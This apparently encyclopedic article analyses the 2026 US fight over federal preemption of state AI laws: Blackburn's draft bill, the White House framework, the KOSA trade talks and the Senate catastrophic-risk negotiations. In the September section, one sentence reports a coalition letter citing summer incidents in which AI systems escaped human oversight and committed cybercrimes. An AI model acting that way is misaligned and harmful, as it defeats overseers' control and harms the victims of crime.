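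Blackburn's proposal and the administration's both favor tools for parents, protection against unauthorized digital replicas and making data centers pay for their power. But the National Law Review notes that they disagree on copyright, developer liability and Section 230. The administration believes that training AI on copyrighted works is legal and wants Congress to leave the question to the courts, while Blackburn wants Congress to decide it in the copyright owners' favor.

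The framework and Blackburn's draft also use preemption for different purposes. The framework would relieve AI companies of many state rules and add few federal ones. Blackburn's draft would impose extensive federal duties on companies while leaving most state laws in force, so it would largely add to the fifty sets of rules that Cruz and Sacks had complained about.

### Three state laws

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, including its provisions on software makers, would survive the March draft. The draft's version of NO FAKES would preserve state claims that exist on the day before enactment, including claims over tools that can produce replicas. States could therefore pass new replica laws through that day. The separate NO FAKES bill of May 2026 has an earlier cutoff, January 2, 2025. The December summary had said the law would "largely preempt" state replica laws and mentioned no exception for existing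 ones.

The White House framework would probably leave in place the core of the ELVIS Act, which protects everyone's voice against any imitator, whether or not the imitator uses AI. The framework is more likely to override the act's provisions on software makers, because it would stop states from penalizing developers for what others do with their models.

A state might require companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they are talking to a machine, and to refer anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis line. That law would be weaker than Blackburn's draft on reminders, which the draft requires every 30 minutes, but stronger on referrals, which the draft does not require. The draft does not explain how to judge whether such a law is "at least as protective" overall. The state law would probably remain in force anyway, because a company could easily obey both laws and the chatbot title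 does not expressly override weaker state laws.

The framework would protect this law less. It would preserve general child protection laws, but this law applies only to chatbots, so its survival would depend on how Congress defined an undue burden. The executive order had directed the framework's drafters not to propose overriding any state child safety laws, so the framework's exemption looks narrower than the order required.

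The three documents treat California's SB 53, which covers safety protocols and incident reports for the most advanced models, differently. Blackburn's December version would have overridden it but replaced it with similar federal duties. Under the March draft, SB 53 would stay in force, and developers would answer to both California and the Energy Department for largely the same models. State laws on frontier AI generally use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The framework would almost certainly override SB 53 because the law regulates how companies develop AI, and the framework proposes no comparable duties. It recommends only that national security agencies be able to understand advanced models and plan for their risks with the developers.

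### Whether the bill "codifies" the executive order

Blackburn's office said in both December and March that the bill would "codify" Trump's executive order. The draft does not literally put the order's provisions into law, since it has no task force to sue states, no list of "onerous" laws and no threat to broadband money. The order also asked Congress for a national standard, but a "minimally burdensome" one that would preempt conflicting state laws.

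In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, Loring and Ryan (2026) accept that the December version sought to codify the order, but they consider the gap between its deregulatory purpose and its "actual regulatory density" the bill's most striking feature. That gap widened in March, when the bill lost its clearest override of state law and gained a full repeal of Section 230.

The claim has some basis, because the order called for federal protections for children and copyright, and the draft provides both. The draft would also write into law a different Trump order, on "woke AI" in government. By April Blackburn was making a more modest claim. She wrote in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* that the bill would accomplish the "six key objectives" of the White House framework. Latham & Watkins counts seven parts in that framework, and the seventh is the preemption of state laws.

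Naming the bill after the president was politically useful. PYMNTS observed that Blackburn was "at pains to avoid openly clashing with the administration."

### Supporters and critics

In the December release from Blackburn's office, two of her allies backed the bill for reasons that are hard to reconcile. Mike Davis, who runs the conservative Article III Project, praised it for carrying out Trump's plan to end the "50-state patchwork" and for resisting "bias mandates" from Democratic states. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, wanted an enforceable standard so that "tech bros can't get rich by exploiting Americans." The March draft serves Bannon's aim better than Davis's, since it leaves most of the patchwork in place and overrides no state's bias rules.

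In April her office collected more endorsements in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026). Maurine Molak of ParentsSOS, who lost a son to online harms, said combining KOSA with safeguards on AI would be a "game changer" for families. David Israelite of the National Music Publishers' Association said the bill would protect songwriters from "fake fair use arguments." Groups concerned with advanced AI, including the AI Policy Network, welcomed the testing program. But the list makes the support look firmer than it is. The Motion Picture Association "appreciates" Blackburn's commitment without endorsing the text, and the Alliance for Secure AI calls parts of the bill a "starting point" for negotiation.

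The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, dismissed the draft as "a mood board for a set of long-standing grievances with Big Tech" in *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point for a Federal AI Framework* (Omaar, 2026). In Blackburn's defense, several of its parts are bipartisan bills that she and others had already worked on. But combining them gives social media companies, AI developers and everyone who relies on Section 230 a reason to oppose the same bill. Loring and Ryan raise a more specific concern that a later administration could turn the bias audits against its own political enemies, so conservatives might come to regret them.

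The civil liberties objection to KOSA, that companies afraid of lawsuits will suppress lawful speech, applies even more strongly to the chatbot duty of care. KOSA lists the harms it covers, protects deliberate searches and bars enforcement based on viewpoint. The chatbot duty has none of these limits and also applies to adults. A cautious company might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide or drugs with anyone. The FTC's minimum safeguards could make the duty more predictable, but the draft gives the commission little guidance on what they should be. Age checks would also end anonymous use of chatbots, although the draft bars companies from sharing or selling the data they collect for the checks.

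Opponents included The New American, a right-wing magazine, which objected that the title of Blackburn's bill treats state regulation as "chaos" and federal regulation as "unifying." That complaint about the title is fair, but it applies less to the bill's text, which would leave states more power over AI than the White House wanted.

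## The 2026 negotiations to trade preemption for child safety and creator laws

Blackburn was leading negotiations with the White House that became public on June 8, 2026. Axios reported in *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* that the administration would support the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification, and in return Congress would override some state AI laws.

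The White House needed sixty votes in the Senate, where Blackburn had helped defeat the last attempt at preemption. Jon Schweppe of the conservative American Principles Project attended one of the White House's meetings on the plan. He said officials understood that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption," according to Politico's *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026).

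Blackburn needed help with the House, where KOSA had died in 2024 after passing the Senate 91 to 3. She was also running for governor of Tennessee, and Trump had not chosen between her and another member of Congress in the race. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, thought a legislative victory would help her in Tennessee.

That Monday, White House officials met four groups that work on child safety and sexual abuse, and separately met technology companies, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. The officials asked the groups about KOSA and the App Store Accountability Act, a bill by Senator Mike Lee of Utah that would make app stores and developers verify their users' ages. But a White House official told Politico that the administration had no position on the proposals, so its support for KOSA, the main thing Blackburn stood to gain, was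 still uncertain.

The June proposal also left out the GUARD Act, which would keep minors away from AI companions. In an interview with The Daily Signal that spring, Blackburn had named that bill and the Senate version of KOSA as her two red lines. The child-safety groups asked for the GUARD Act, and Schweppe thought the officials were receptive.

### How much a "subject" covers

Blackburn's office called its approach subject-matter preemption. A spokesperson told Politico that the plan was "not blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety" and would only stop states "from legislating on the same subject matter addressed in the package." Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* describes the plan as narrower than earlier proposals. It is narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but how much narrower depends on how the bill defines each subject.

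A state law that requires a parent's consent before a child opens a social media account would survive if Congress preempts state laws on "design features that harm minors," but not if it preempts those on "children's online safety." KOSA is mostly about platform design, so it may not replace the consent requirement with anything equivalent.

At a conference on June 17, Blackburn described a broad bill that would cover children's online safety, creators' intellectual property, protection of communities from high electricity rates and job losses, and censorship and bias in the training of AI systems. "States will not be able to legislate on these areas," she said, according to MLex (2026). States could still legislate on consumer protection and other matters outside the four areas, and the FTC would do much of the enforcement.

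Taken literally, that covers a great deal of state law. State commissions set most retail electricity rates, and "bias" could include the discrimination by hiring software that Colorado had tried to prevent. Blackburn probably did not mean to go that far, but she took no questions. "There's no such thing as a light touch for preemption," said Melanie Sachs, a Maine legislator in the audience who had led an effort to pause data center construction in her state.

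The White House's talking points also suggested a broad reading. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* that officials told the child-safety groups the package would override state laws conflicting with KOSA or the app store bill. But the officials also raised the possibility of overriding all state social media protections, including parental consent rules, as well as state versions of the GUARD Act. Since the federal GUARD Act was not in the package, states could have lost their rules on children's chatbots with no federal ones to replace them. Blackburn had rejected the 2025 moratorium because it would have had the same effect.

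The Senate version of KOSA also has a clause allowing stricter state laws, which would conflict with a rule barring states from legislating on the same subject. The package would have needed to drop the clause or explain how the two fit together. NO FAKES raised a similar problem, because a general ban on state laws about creators' rights could have undone its exemption for existing laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

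### The three-year block and the House bill

The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026), citing Axios, mistakenly reported that Blackburn's package would "block state AI regulation for three years." Axios gives the three-year term to a different bill, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Next Web seems to have merged the two, since it also attributed to Blackburn's package the House bill's plans for a federal AI standards center and for risk checks before a model's release. Neither Blackburn's office nor Axios gave her package a time limit. A ban with no end date would be worse for the states because it would last until Congress changed it.

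The House bill, the Great American AI Act, appeared as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

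The House bill would have displaced California's SB 53 but kept state rules on how companies offer chatbots to children. Blackburn's package could have displaced those chatbot rules but, as far as her office described it, would have kept SB 53.

The House bill also drew criticism. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called its preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. In a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026), the lawyer Andy Jung described the three-year limit and the exemption for laws on AI use as real concessions. But he noted that the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy had rejected the draft as a basis for "productive dialogue." Axios took Blackburn's talks as a sign that the House bill was no longer the likely vehicle for preemption.

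### Objections to the trade

Child-safety groups wanted KOSA but worried about what would be given up in exchange. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that some people in the White House wanted the broadest preemption they could get, and that his group would oppose any bill that overrode more than it protected. Another conservative advocate told Politico that preemption was normal, but that it was not normal to trade a children's bill for broader preemption. The advocate feared that this would block "some future action that we need on the state level."

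Blackburn answered that the package covered only what was in the bill. That would meet Cochrane's test if the text replaced each lost state power with a federal protection. It would not fully resolve the concern about future products, because nobody can write a federal protection against a product that does not exist yet. States had moved quickly on companion chatbots for this reason. Some advocates told Mitchell they would wait to see the wording before endorsing anything, which was sensible after the clause that spoiled the 2025 compromise.

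Meta's reported decision to drop its opposition made some advocates more suspicious. One who had worked on KOSA said that if Meta could accept the bill, it might be "a KOSA that I wouldn't want." But Meta had another reason to like the package, because the app store bill would move some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google. Blackburn also said at the June conference that courtroom losses in New Mexico and California had made technology companies more willing to deal with Washington. Meta's change of position is therefore weak evidence that anyone had watered KOSA down.

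Free-speech groups objected more to the child safety and creator bills Blackburn wanted than to the preemption she would accept in return. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression warned that the bills together would "fundamentally change the internet as we know it," The Next Web reported. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, supports preemption but wanted the White House to reject the deal. He points out that the app store bill covers apps regardless of content, so adults would have to prove their age to download a weather app or a Bible. He argues that under NO FAKES, platforms would delete content first and leave users to get lawful parody restored.

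Blackburn told The Daily Signal that protecting children "is not an infringement of free speech," and cited the New Mexico and Los Angeles cases as support for a duty of care. Those cases help her show that platforms have harmed children, but they do not settle whether a particular federal remedy is constitutional. Supporters of age checks have a better precedent in the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites, though age checks for every app are much harder to defend. A federal judge had already found that a Texas app store law similar to Lee's bill probably violates the First Amendment, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, a blog post by an opponent of these bills.

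The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors preemption, wanted Congress to take up the issues separately. In ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), Ash Johnson argued that tying preemption to unfinished and flawed bills was "one step forward and several steps back." This is reasonable advice about lawmaking, but it doesn't address how preemption would get enough votes. Negotiators turned to the trade because preemption alone, which Johnson preferred, had already failed twice in 2025.

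It is unclear whether the trade would have gained more votes than it lost. KOSA had 75 Senate sponsors from both parties, and attaching preemption risked driving off the Democrats among them. Trahan, who was willing to support some preemption, told Politico that everything she had heard about Blackburn's effort "sounded partisan to me." Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported in late June that White House factions also disagreed about how far preemption should go.

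The House passed its own version of KOSA, in the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117 on June 29, still without a duty of care. *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act* (Casper, 2026) reports that KOSA's Democratic supporters in the Senate also complained that the House text covered fewer platforms. Blumenthal called the House version "dead in the Senate," The Washington Times reported. Blackburn said she was grateful that the White House had "signaled its support for the duty of care." Trump could probably have helped her most by getting House Republicans to accept a duty of care.

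### The Oval Office meeting and the August vote

Trump met Blackburn, Cruz and other Senate Republicans on July 20 and did not endorse the package. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) cites conflicting accounts of Cruz's view. Politico's sources said he doubted that the package could pass the Senate, while Punchbowl News later reported that he would back it. Blackburn said after the meeting that she wanted to get the agreement "across the finish line before the end of the year." The two chambers had only 33 shared working days left.

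The next day Cruz said publicly that if Blackburn introduced her bill with narrow AI preemption, "it's my intention to mark it up," meaning that his committee would debate, amend and vote on it. He added that he would expect to support it, according to NAMIC (2026), an insurers' trade association. The offer was generous, since Blackburn had walked out of a deal with him a year earlier.

She had said on June 17 that details could emerge as soon as the following week. Five weeks later, Cruz was still saying only that the bill might be introduced, and it is unclear whether it ever was. Publishing the text would have shown exactly which state laws it would override. The White House might have withdrawn its support if the list was narrow, and the child-safety groups would have withdrawn theirs if it was broad.

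On August 5 the Commerce Committee approved Blackburn's substitute text of KOSA as a standalone bill by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). AI preemption appears in neither that record nor Cruz's description of the bill. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska proposed an amendment on mental health advertising, but the committee's leaders said they wanted a clean version of KOSA, and he withdrew it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Cantwell, who had fought the moratorium, spoke in favor of the bill. The substitute almost certainly did not override state AI laws, since such a contentious clause would hardly have passed on a voice vote.

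The committee also approved Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which is less strict than the GUARD Act's ban. It would require parental consent before a teenager could open a chatbot account and would let parents oversee how the account is used. NO FAKES was not on the agenda.

Blackburn got a committee vote on the bill she cared about most without giving up any state law in return, and the White House got no preemption. At the session, she said of the bill, "We are going to get it signed into law." But the vote did not win over the House, and Cruz said negotiations there would continue.

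### The autumn talks

By September the Senate's main AI negotiation was about catastrophic risk, and Blackburn was not leading it. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

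Stan, relying on a Reuters report, describes a draft that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, though the senators had published no text and the extent of the override was unknown. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), one option was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

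This was again an exchange of federal rules for state ones, but in principle the two matched more closely than in the June package. Federal safety duties would replace state laws that address the same risks, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In June, the White House had hoped to use bills on children and deepfakes to win preemption that might reach well beyond those subjects. A draft that overrode all state AI laws in return for rules on a handful of the largest models would likewise have preempted state laws on matters the federal rules did not cover.

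On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiations faced difficulties after Cantwell raised concerns on X, though the bill was still the most likely route to action that year.

On September 16 a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. In a letter published by ARI (2026), the coalition cited incidents that summer in which AI systems had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. It argued that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." The signers included consumer groups, AI safety organizations and Cochrane's Institute for Family Studies, so some of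 the people who had distrusted the June trade also distrusted this one.

Cantwell had her own framework for frontier AI by early October. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a review for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued for a single federal statute preempting state laws, as Cruz and Sacks had in 2025. That summer's incidents had strengthened the case for federal safety rules, but they had not persuaded the states' defenders that those rules should bar states from setting stricter ones.

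Congress might again use the annual defense bill to pass technology measures. In June, Senators Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Dick Durbin of Illinois had filed amendments on explicit deepfakes and on lawsuits against companies that host child sexual abuse material, Axios reported. Neither was a proposal to preempt state AI laws. The Nexus of Privacy also expected late attempts to attach children's online safety bills to the defense bill, as had happened in 2022 and 2024.

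### Blackburn's election as governor

Tennessee elected Blackburn governor on November 3. Her Senate term runs until 2031, as Zweifel-Keegan noted, so she would have stayed in the negotiations if she had lost. She is due to leave the Senate in January, when the current Congress ends and any bill it has not passed lapses. If KOSA has not passed by then, Blumenthal will need a new Republican partner to reintroduce it.

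As of early December, Congress had still not overridden the states' AI laws. Duball had pointed out in July that Blackburn, as governor, might turn her ideas on technology into the kind of state bills her package was meant to prevent.
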